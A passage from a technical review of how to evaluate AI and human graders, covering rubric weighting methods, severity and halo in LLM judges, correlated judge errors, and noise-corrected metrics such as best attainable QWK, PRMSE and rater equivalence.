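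They tested the rubrics by having GPT-4o choose the better of two responses. On the benchmark JudgeBench, it was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% with a simple generated rubric. Splitting vague criteria and removing redundant ones raised accuracy to 70.0% with equal weights, and the correlation-based weights raised it only slightly further, to 73.3%.

*Not All Criteria Matter* compares weighting methods more directly, because every method uses the same criteria and verdicts. A language model decides which criterion in each pair is more important, and an algorithm converts these decisions into weights. Across six benchmarks, these weights raised accuracy over equal weights by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, compared with 0.9 to 2.7 for the correlation-based weights. The researchers chose two settings of their own method separately for each benchmark, which may have favored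 it. The method also does not directly prevent double counting. If the model finds all five chest-pain criteria equally important, the shared property keeps 60% of the weight.

*Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the language model can't keep relying on the same shortcut. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the average score from the stronger judge late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 on medical questions and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. The method is less effective when criteria overlap. If three criteria test the same property and each has a 50% chance of being left out, the property disappears from the reward in only 12.5% of steps. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises this to 50%, and the researchers report that it improved results further.

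### Rubric Response Theory

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* replaces the sum with an estimate of quality. Its method, Rubric Response Theory, resembles the item response models for raters, with criteria in place of raters:

P(response meets criterion j) = Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

Here z is the response's quality, bⱼ is the criterion's difficulty, and aⱼ describes how sharply the criterion separates good responses from poor ones. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A small network predicts aⱼ and bⱼ from the prompt and the criterion's wording, and training updates the network with new verdicts. The reward is the most probable value of z given all the verdicts, assuming that quality is normally distributed.

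For example, a rubric might have three criteria with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, each with a = 1. If one response fails only the hardest criterion and another fails only the easiest, a sum with equal weights gives both 0.67. If quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the new method gives the first response 0.34 and the second 0.25, because failing an easy criterion is strong evidence of low quality.

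The method assumes that all the criteria measure one shared quality, and that verdicts are independent once the model accounts for that quality. A rubric that rewards both brevity and completeness can violate the first assumption. Overlapping criteria violate the second, because the model counts repeats of the same verdict as separate evidence. In the paper's own check, the shared quality explained 73% to 85% of the dependence between verdicts, and the rest was concentrated in criteria with similar wording. The method therefore still needs a rubric without duplicate criteria.

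The trained Qwen3.5-4B met 1.7 percentage points more criteria than a version trained with a weighted sum. The difference was −0.2 points for a smaller model and +0.1 for a model from another family, and each condition had only one training run. The scores are also based on rubric verdicts, so they do not show that the answers were better overall.

When the researchers added verifier errors to particular criteria, the method's rewards stayed closer to the error-free ones than a simple count of met criteria did. The simple count did better when errors affected all criteria equally or when the verifier was more lenient toward responses of a certain length. Combining verdicts more carefully does not remove an error that affects the whole checklist.

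## Language models as raters

A language model can grade every response in a dataset with the same instructions and without fatigue, so its grades may contain less random error than a person's. But models also have rater effects such as severity and halo. When one model replaces forty people, its biases are no longer partly cancelled out by those of other graders.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested essay graders for these effects in an August 2026 audit with preregistered hypotheses and methods. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and eleven of them also graded 1,400 English essays from ASAP. Each model graded every essay at least three times, so the models' averages cannot differ because they graded different essays.

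### Similar correlations, different severity

On the Brazilian exam's 1,000-point scale, the most lenient model, Llama 3.3 70B, graded an average of 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded 189 points below them. Correlations with the human scores, which were between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 models, do not reflect this 219-point spread because adding a constant to every grade leaves a correlation unchanged.

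The human scores came from online essay-correction services, with one score per essay and no information about the raters, so it is uncertain how far each model was from a proper human standard. The spread between models, however, does not depend on these scores.

On the ASAP prompts, the models' average grades spanned 15% to 33% of the score range, while the averages of the first and second human grades differed by 1% or less. Sunkavalli estimates from this that severity varied 8 to 15 times as much among models as among trained raters. That ratio is probably too high, because if many people contributed to each set of human grades, their differences in severity would largely cancel in the averages. Even so, severity accounted for 16.7% of the variance in the models' grades of the Brazilian essays, compared with 1.6% for the human raters in the Chinese entrance examination.

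Language models grade more harshly than people in some studies and more leniently in others. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), a language model often found real mistakes in students' proofs but deducted more for them than teaching assistants did. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), which compared ratings of hate speech, every language model was less severe than the median human. The rubric's wording can also affect how severe models are relative to each other. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubric, the models' order of severity barely changed in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed considerably in English (0.56).

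Severity did not clearly affect which model agreed best with the human scores. Correcting for it reversed some rankings by QWK, but every reversal was small enough that it could be due to chance. Severity matters most when a grade has a fixed meaning, such as a pass mark.

### New versions of the same model

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays:

| Older and newer model | Change in average grade |
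|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance could explain. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 from one year to the next would see its students' average score fall by 133 points even if their writing had not changed. QWK also changed in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had predicted that it would stay the same while severity shifted. The models all ran on one hosting platform, so its software may have contributed to the shifts. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 during the study, so only 11 models graded the English essays.

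A school can check for such a shift by having both versions grade the same essays. With 20 essays, this check had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. Detecting the 19-point shift reliably took about 100 essays.

### Repeated calls and calibration

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can grade the same response differently from one call to the next. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models rate each response ten times. Even the most consistent models gave their own most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time.

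Averaging a few calls mostly solves this problem. In Sunkavalli's audit, nine of the 12 models reached a reliability of 0.80 with one call, and the other three did so with two. But this statistic measures only whether a model reproduces its own grades. On the Brazilian essays, the variance between repeated calls was 1,877. Differences in severity between models added 4,048, and differences in how each model graded particular essays and topics added 3,716. Averaging unlimited calls to one model would remove only the variance between calls, which is 19% of the total. These figures don't include errors common to all 12 models.

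On three of the four ASAP prompts, even the best model's typical error was larger than the typical gap between the two human raters. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) reports better results, with its best models correlating with human grades at least as well as two human graders did with each other. However, the models had an easier target because the two graders had first reconciled their disagreements.

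Girrbach and colleagues also tested getting a stable score from one call by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a 7 and 0.4 to an 8, the score is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.4. Weighting also breaks ties, which are common because models give most responses high ratings. On a five-level scale, one 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the same rating to both responses in 42.5% of pairs. Weighting does not correct the scores of a model that grades too severely.

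Correcting a model's severity requires human grades. Sunkavalli calculated each model's average difference from the human scores on a small sample and subtracted it from the model's other grades. This reduced the typical error from 191 points to 167 with 10 human-graded essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Adjusting the spread of the grades as well reduced it to 154. Some of the remaining error is noise in the human scores.

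With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before calibration, judged against the human scores, and wrongly passed 1%. Calibration on 100 essays reduced wrong fails to 10% but raised wrong passes to 16%. Because 26% of the decisions were still wrong, Sunkavalli concludes that none of the models should make pass/fail decisions alone.

A single correction falls short partly because a model's severity can depend on the quality of the essay. On the Brazilian essays, the models were too generous with weak work and too harsh with strong work. Errors in the human scores can create this pattern by themselves, because the highest scores tend to include some that are too high. Sunkavalli therefore sorted the ASAP essays by one rater's grade and compared the models' scores with the other rater's. The pattern remained on two of the four prompts, was absent on one and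 reversed on the other.

### Halo and separate calls for each trait

Sunkavalli measured halo by correlating residuals between traits, where a residual is the difference between the actual grade and the one predicted by a many-facet Rasch model. The average correlation was 0.26 for language models on the Brazilian essays and 0.15 for trained human raters on ASAP. The difference barely exceeded the registered plan's 0.10 margin for excess halo.

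The comparison mixed two languages and two rubrics, so Sunkavalli then had the models grade the same ASAP essays on the same traits as the human raters. This reversed the result. The models' median correlations were 0.19 on the first prompt and 0.37 on the second, lower than the human raters' 0.36 and 0.47 on the first and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second.

Neither result is secure. The human raters' correlations were between 0.00 and 0.26 in the first analysis and rose in the second only because it fitted the human and machine grades together. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and admits that the second check might not have happened if the first result had been less welcome.

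There is clearer evidence for a remedy, which is to grade each trait in a separate call. When six cheaper models did this, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six models. Separate calls prevent one high grade from raising the next, which can happen in a single call because the model generates later grades from text that includes its earlier ones.

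### Harsher grades for grammar

A model can also grade some traits more harshly than others. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five open models on several essay collections. On the five-point scale for the ELLIPSE essays, the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, graded only 0.12 points too low for cohesion, but 1.04 too low for grammar and 1.05 too low for conventions. Its prompt left out that the writers were learning English, so the model may have applied the standard of a native speaker.

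Each trait therefore needs its own calibration. The model's average error across the six traits was −0.66, but adding 0.66 to every grade would leave grammar 0.38 points too low and cohesion 0.54 points too high.

Giving the model the full rubric instead of just the trait names lowered average QWK on ELLIPSE from 0.32 to 0.24, but raised it from 0.53 to 0.60 on essays with a single overall score.

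Kucia and colleagues report that five essays were usually enough to detect the bias on ELLIPSE, but measuring it precisely takes more. If the model's errors on individual essays have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the estimated correction has a standard error of 0.27 points with five essays and 0.06 with 100.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, also found that language models gave low grades on ELLIPSE. In the human labels, 36.3% of grades were at level 4 or 5, but none of the three language models put more than 4.2% of its grades there. Perplexity's Decider, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers, was less severe. It matched the labels 51.0% of the time, about as often as the human raters matched one another (51.4%). Rounding also affects these comparisons, because nearly half of the ELLIPSE labels fall halfway between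 two levels. With a different form of question, the Decider's grades were 0.46 levels too low when compared with labels rounded up, but almost exactly right when compared with labels rounded down.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Combining several models can reduce the influence of one unusually severe judge. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro was stricter than the two other judges, and a majority vote limited its effect. But a vote cannot correct mistakes that most of the judges share. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges provide about as much information as this number of independent ones:

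n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391 = 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel, but identifying that member requires trusted labels.

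More accurate judges can have more strongly correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on one benchmark, but their errors correlated at 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the combined panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models, so a higher effective number does not always produce a better vote.

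Rao and Callison-Burch found the same problem in rubric grading. They took the 84 errors that Jev, another model that chooses from fixed answers, made with the most confidence, and checked three language models' verdicts on the same items. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer 96.0% of the time, while the expected rate was 50.3% if their errors were independent. Combining the judges' verdicts did not significantly improve on the best single judge.

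Some of these shared errors may be defensible grades. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on data with several human raters, 62 were on items that had divided the raters. But ambiguity cannot explain all the shared errors, because Kohli's nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Models may also share a standard that differs from people's. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with three human raters on answers in eight Indian languages. For linguistic acceptability, scores correlated at 0.36 among the models and 0.36 among the people, but at only 0.21 between models and people. For task quality, which raters could check against explicit requirements, the correlation between models and people was 0.42, close to the 0.47 among people. Averaging the scores of more models brought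 them closer to the models' shared standard, but not to the human one.

### Disagreement as a signal for human review

When models disagree about a response, people often do too. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated yes/no classification tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts per study. The three researchers and 13 language models labeled every text independently. Disagreement among the models is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share that answered "yes", and ranges from 0 to 0.5. In the seven studies where the researchers agreed most, the models' average disagreement was 0.075 on texts that the researchers labeled unanimously and 0.250, roughly an 11–2 split, on texts that divided the researchers.

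Nakamura and colleagues propose that people review a small random sample first and then concentrate on texts on which the models disagree. This review can also expose unclear instructions. After the researchers clarified one set of instructions, their agreement with each other (Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure) rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed with them more. The two weakest models did worse with the longer instructions.

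In Kohli's results, the nine judges disagreed on 681 of 1,000 items, and their majority answer was wrong on about 251 of these. They were unanimous on the other 319 and wrong on about 29. Reviewing every disputed item would find 90% of the errors, but people would have to read 68% of the items. The team would miss the 29 unanimous errors unless it also checked a random sample of unanimous items.

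Repeated answers from a single model are cheaper to collect. *Towards Transparent AI Grading* tested a measure called semantic entropy on 2,750 short answers from school tests, each with two human grades. GPT-4 wrote six explanations for a grade, and a second step grouped those with the same meaning. If pⱼ is the share of explanations in group j, then

H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

Entropy is 0 when all six explanations are equivalent and 0.87 when they fall into groups of four, one and one. The correlation between entropy and the gap between the two human grades was only 0.17. It was about 0.2 in biology and English, but nearly zero in science and English language arts. A random answer with a large gap between its grades would have higher entropy than a random answer without one 59.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

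Two human grades can match by chance on an ambiguous answer, so the true relationship may be somewhat stronger. Still, the measure is too weak to use alone for deciding which answers need review. The study did not test whether simpler measures, such as the variation in GPT-4's grades, would work equally well.

Collecting more expert grades for a disputed response will add little if experts are evenly split and the judge already predicts this. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) separates such disagreement from the judge's uncertainty about what experts think. On sentence pairs with 100 human labels each, choosing items by estimates of this uncertainty removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for choosing them by total uncertainty. Choosing the items with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3, so the statistical model had no clear advantage over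 that simple rule.

Asking the judge to state its confidence worked badly. Lail had GPT-5.6 Terra predict the rolls of loaded dice from written descriptions. Its average stated confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information about the die, and 15 when the description was detailed and the model's predictions were almost perfect.

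## Testing an AI grader against noisy labels

An AI grader that gave every response its exact true score would still disagree with the labels in its test set. If a response has a true score of 3.4 and both raters give it a 3, the label is 3, and the perfect grader's 3.4 counts as an error. The agreement between two human raters, which developers often treat as the upper limit for an AI grader, is too low a limit because an averaged label contains less error than a single rater's grade. Uto uses classical test theory to derive two better reference points.

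### The best attainable QWK

Let Y be the average of two raters' grades, so that Y = T + ε̄, where T is the true score and ε̄ is the average of the two errors. The errors are unrelated to the true score, so the covariance of T and Y is simply Var(T). A perfect grader's scores therefore correlate with the labels at

Cor(T, Y) = Var(T) / √(Var(T) · Var(Y)) = √(Var(T) / Var(Y)) = √ρ_Y

where ρ_Y is the reliability of the averaged label.

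To get from a correlation r to QWK, Uto uses a standard approximation:

QWK ≈ r · 2·s_M·s_Y / (s_M² + s_Y² + (m_M − m_Y)²)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the grader's scores (M) and the labels (Y). The fraction equals 1 if the scores and labels have the same mean and standard deviation, and is smaller otherwise, so the best attainable QWK is about √ρ_Y.

The second reference point is the QWK of a grader whose errors are as large as one human rater's but independent of the raters' errors. Its scores have the reliability of a single rater, ρ₁, and correlate with the labels at √(ρ₁ρ_Y), whereas two human raters' grades correlate at only ρ₁.

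If ρ₁ is 0.50, averaging two grades gives ρ_Y = 0.67. The highest QWK an AI grader can reach against the averaged grade is then √0.67 = 0.82, and a single rater would reach √(0.50 × 0.67) = 0.58. The two raters agree with each other at only 0.50.

Uto checked the first formula on simulated grades with five levels of noise. The perfect grader's actual QWK was always within about 0.01 of the estimated ceiling. At the highest noise level, the perfect grader's QWK was 0.80, while QWK between the two simulated raters was 0.48.

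A perfect grader reaches the ceiling only if the developer stretches its scores until they are as spread out as the labels. True scores vary less than labels do, so in the example above a perfect grader's unstretched scores would have a QWK of 0.80. Stretching them raises QWK to 0.82 but moves them away from the true scores.

### Results on ASAP and ELLIPSE

Uto calculated both reference points for the two main essay datasets and compared them with the QWK of a BERT model. The tables also include published results for two stronger models, NPCR and MTAA. NPCR learns from comparisons between pairs of essays, and MTAA is trained on several tasks at once.

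| ASAP prompt | Best attainable | Single-rater level | Two human raters | BERT | NPCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.915 | 0.777 | 0.721 | 0.803 | 0.856 |
| 2 | 0.947 | 0.855 | 0.814 | 0.698 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.932 | 0.818 | 0.769 | 0.647 | 0.756 |
| 4 | 0.959 | 0.885 | 0.851 | 0.764 | 0.851 |
| 5 | 0.927 | 0.804 | 0.753 | 0.779 | 0.847 |
| 6 | 0.935 | 0.824 | 0.776 | 0.777 | 0.858 |
| 7 | 0.916 | 0.778 | 0.721 | 0.824 | 0.838 |
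| 8 | 0.879 | 0.697 | 0.629 | 0.723 | 0.779 |
| **Average** | 0.926 | 0.805 | 0.754 | 0.752 | 0.817 |

| ELLIPSE trait | Best attainable | Single-rater level | Two human raters | BERT | MTAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 0.818 | 0.581 | 0.504 | 0.476 | 0.630 |
| Syntax | 0.817 | 0.578 | 0.501 | 0.533 | 0.690 |
| Vocabulary | 0.799 | 0.547 | 0.469 | 0.534 | 0.670 |
| Phraseology | 0.814 | 0.573 | 0.496 | 0.531 | 0.690 |
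| Grammar | 0.828 | 0.597 | 0.522 | 0.592 | 0.720 |
| Conventions | 0.823 | 0.588 | 0.511 | 0.564 | 0.710 |
| **Average** | 0.816 | 0.577 | 0.501 | 0.538 | 0.685 |

On ELLIPSE, BERT exceeded the agreement between human raters on five of the six traits but did not reach the single-rater level on any. MTAA exceeded the single-rater level on all six. On ASAP, NPCR exceeded the single-rater level on five of the eight prompts, and BERT did so on three. Every model remained below the best attainable QWK.

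The comparison with NPCR and MTAA is approximate. NPCR's results appear to use ASAP's original labels, which for some prompts are not averages, and MTAA's results use a different training/test split of the ELLIPSE essays. The reference points are also estimates, and Uto does not give confidence intervals for them.

A QWK of 0.70 is a common minimum for using an AI grader, but these results show why a fixed minimum can mislead. On ASAP, BERT passes on prompt 4 (0.764), where it is well below the level of a single rater, and on prompt 8 (0.723), where it is above that level. On ELLIPSE, a grader as accurate as a trained human rater would fail.

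### When raters share a bias

Uto warns that the real ceiling may be lower if raters share a bias. In the earlier example of raters who all preferred long responses, two raters' grades correlated at 0.80, but quality accounted for only half of the variance in each grade. The formulas give a ceiling of 0.94 and a single-rater level of 0.84. A grader that measured quality perfectly and ignored length would correlate with the averaged labels at only 0.75, so it would look worse than a human rater. A grader that had also learned the preference for length could reach 0.94.

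The same problem affects yes/no decisions. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, by Resnick, Kong and colleagues, describes a test set in which 90% of the labels are correct. A perfect classifier would match 90% of the labels. A classifier that copied every wrong label and made the same number of mistakes elsewhere would also match 90%, but it would be right on only 80% of the items. No correction can distinguish the two classifiers without an assumption about how the classifier's errors relate to the raters' errors.

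### Fair comparisons with human raters

Studies often compare how well an AI grader agrees with an averaged label to how well two individual raters agree with each other. Resnick and colleagues call this kind of comparison misleading, because the averaged label is easier to match. In the example with a single-rater reliability of 0.50, a grader exactly as accurate as one rater would seem to beat the human raters by 0.58 to 0.50.

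The opposite mistake is to compare a rater with a label that includes the rater's own grade. With the same reliability, one rater's grades correlate at 0.87 with the average of that rater's and a second rater's grades, while a perfect AI grader's grades would correlate with that average at only 0.82.

In *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, human raters agreed with the labels more than the best model did on one set of essays, but less than the models did on another. The labels for the main set, which was in French, depended heavily on two raters' grades. Those raters had a QWK of 0.91 with the labels and matched them exactly 75% of the time, compared with 0.89 and 60% for the best model. The second set contained 961 essays, each graded by between 9 and 55 people, so no single grade had much influence on the label. On this set, two randomly chosen raters had QWKs of 0.88 and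 0.89, while the models had 0.91 to 0.92. The raters' influence on the labels probably explains much of the reversal, although the researchers also chose the essays differently for the two sets.

A fair comparison measures the AI grader and a human rater against the same labels. If those labels come from rater A, a team can measure how well the AI grader agrees with rater A and use rater B's agreement with rater A on the same responses as the benchmark.

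### PRMSE: accuracy against the true scores

QWK mixes the AI grader's errors with the raters'. The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) removes the raters' random errors and estimates how well the AI grader predicts true scores:

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error against true scores) / Var(T)

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the grader does no better than giving every response the average score.

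Nobody can observe the true scores, but two grades per response are enough to estimate both parts of the fraction. Half the mean squared difference between the two grades estimates V, the error variance of one rater. The average of two grades has an error variance of V/2, so

PRMSE = 1 − (D − V/2) / (Var(Y) − V/2)

D is the mean squared difference between the AI grader's scores and the averaged labels. In the invented example below, the AI grader and the responses stay the same, but the labels come from two different pairs of raters.

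| | Consistent raters | Inconsistent raters |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared difference between the two raters | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| Error variance of one rater (V) | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Variance of the averaged labels | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| Mean squared difference between AI grader and labels (D) | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| R² = 1 − D/Var(Y) | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| PRMSE | 0.75 | 0.75 |

For the consistent raters, PRMSE is 1 − (0.35 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 0.75. For the inconsistent raters, it is 1 − (0.65 − 0.50)/(1.10 − 0.50), which is also 0.75. Ordinary R², which treats the labels as correct, makes the grader look much worse with the inconsistent raters.

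In a 2020 simulation, Loukina and colleagues used 10,000 responses whose true scores they knew. They created four groups of raters, with correlations between grades from raters in the same group ranging from 0.40 to 0.80. They then compared one AI grader, whose R² against the true scores was 0.80, with pairs of raters from each group.

| Measure for the same AI grader | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
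| Correlation with the average of two raters | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| R² with the average of two raters | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| PRMSE | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Subtracting the correlation between the human raters from the grader's correlation with their grades did not solve the problem. The difference ranged from 0.05 to 0.30 and was largest when the raters were worst.

Loukina and colleagues also tested 25 AI graders of varying accuracy against different pairs of raters, as happens when studies use different datasets. Some almost perfect graders ranked below some mediocre ones when the measure was how far they exceeded human agreement. PRMSE ranked the graders consistently with their real accuracy. The simulated errors were random and unrelated to the response, as PRMSE assumes, so the test does not show how well PRMSE works when errors are concentrated on hard responses.

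PRMSE also needs enough double-scored responses to estimate the raters' errors. With only 100 double-scored responses and the least consistent raters, some estimates were around 1.6, although the true value cannot exceed 1. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000, or perhaps 500 if the raters' grades correlate above 0.65. The reliability of the estimate depends on this number rather than on the percentage of the test set that is double-scored. The double-scored responses should be a random sample, and many raters should share the scoring.

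### How high PRMSE should be

A grader can agree with raters better than they agree with one another and still be inaccurate. ETS reports these results for five short-answer questions in social studies:

| Question | QWK, two humans | QWK, AI grader and human | PRMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

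On questions 2 to 4, the AI grader was probably more accurate than one human rater, but a third or more of the variation in true scores remained unexplained.

Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues looked for a sensible minimum PRMSE in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (2023). They started with an AI grader that had a PRMSE of 0.986 on one question from an English test for schoolchildren. They then deliberately made its scores worse and recalculated the results of 11,532 students.

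In a shortened version of the test, the question was worth 8.7% of the points. With the original AI scores, 98.8% of students received the same proficiency level as with human grades. When the researchers added enough noise to reduce PRMSE to 0.46, that share fell to 90.0%. In the full test, where the question was worth 4.7%, it fell only from 99.3% to 96.8%.

Graders with similar PRMSE values can affect students differently. In the shortened test, raising all the AI scores until PRMSE fell to 0.66 left 92.2% of students at the same level. Stretching the scores until PRMSE fell to 0.68 left 98.7% at the same level.

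Casabianca and colleagues suggest 0.70 as a possible minimum unless there is other evidence for using the scores. Between 0.70 and about 0.95, they think the decision should depend on how much the AI scores contribute to the result and what is at stake for the student. These thresholds are judgments based on a single question, and a program that grades several questions automatically may need higher values for each.

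Casabianca and colleagues also mention a question with a QWK of 0.86 but a PRMSE of 0.25, and they do not explain the gap. Rounding can produce such a gap. Suppose half of the responses deserve a 0 and half a 1, and the raters make no errors. A grader that predicts 0.4 for the first half and 0.6 for the second has a QWK of 1 after rounding, but its unrounded scores have a PRMSE of 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36. A team should therefore calculate PRMSE on the scores it will use.

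Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) include PRMSE among the measures for scores from generative AI because it accounts for errors in human ratings. They also call for further evidence that the scores are valid.

### Rater equivalence

Resnick and colleagues measure an AI system's performance by the number of human raters needed to match it. They set aside one rater's label for each item and predict it by combining the labels from a panel of one or more other raters. They repeat this with different raters set aside and plot the average score for each panel size. The AI system's rater equivalence is the size of the panel that predicts the set-aside labels as well as the system does.

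A classifier that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments scored 7.63 raters after the researchers adjusted its probabilities to match how often people reported attacks, and 4.24 without the adjustment. A classifier of news credibility scored only 0.48 raters, which is like asking one person about 48% of the items and using the average answer for the rest.

The result depends heavily on how the human labels are combined. One method learned from other items how informative a given set of votes is, and under it, Reddit votes predicted which of two images people would prefer as well as 2.39 raters did. When the prediction was just the share of raters who chose each image, Reddit votes matched 11.41 raters. This simpler method treats a single vote as near certainty, which makes the human panel's predictions worse and whatever is compared with the panel look better.

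Resnick and colleagues recommend testing an AI grader against one rater at a time because a majority vote exaggerates agreement. If 60% of people would call a comment an attack, a classifier that says "attack" agrees with 60% of them, but it will almost always match the majority of a large panel. This also suits responses with more than one defensible grade, since the AI grader can get credit for predicting how opinion divides. But if each item has one correct answer and only correctness matters, the researchers prove that no fixed panel size guarantees the right result, so the developer needs verified answers.

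Classical test theory gives a rough version of rater equivalence for essay scores. Let R be the squared correlation between the AI grader's scores and the true scores. Setting R equal to the reliability of an average of k raters and solving for k gives

k = R(1 − ρ₁) / (ρ₁(1 − R))

On ELLIPSE, BERT's scores had an average correlation of 0.571 with the labels. Dividing by the ceiling of 0.816 corrects for label noise and gives a correlation of 0.70 with the true scores, which squares to R = 0.49. With ρ₁ = 0.50, BERT is about as reliable as one rater. MTAA's correlation of 0.717 gives R = 0.77 and k = 3.4 raters, but the same caution about its different test set applies.

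Rater equivalence depends on which raters the system is compared with. The AI grader in the simulation by Loukina and colleagues correlated with the true scores at about 0.91, so R = 0.83. By this formula, it was equivalent to about seven of the least consistent raters but only 1.2 of the most consistent ones.

### Which measure to use

| Question | Measure | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| How much could QWK still improve on this test set? | Best attainable QWK, √ρ_Y | Two independent grades per response, averaged or added to make the label |
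| Is the AI grader as accurate as one rater? | Single-rater level, √(ρ₁ρ_Y), or agreement with the same separate rater | Two independent grades per response |
| How accurate is it, and how does it compare with a grader tested elsewhere? | PRMSE | About 1,000 randomly chosen double-scored responses, and single grades for the rest |
| How many raters is it worth? | Rater equivalence | At least k + 1 grades per response to compare it with k raters |
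| Has it learned a bias that the raters share? | Accuracy on trusted labels | Verified answers or grades from outside the pool |

ASAP and ELLIPSE have two grades per response, which is enough for the first three measures. A direct test of rater equivalence sets one grade aside as the target, which leaves only one for the human panel. The test can therefore show that an AI grader is equivalent to at least one rater, but not whether it is equivalent to two or five.

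A team that only wants to choose between two AI graders can often use ordinary measures if it tests both on the same labels. Random errors in those labels lower both graders' results, but on a large test set they should not favor either. A bias shared by the raters can still favor the grader that has learned it, as in the filtering experiment with Portuguese essays.
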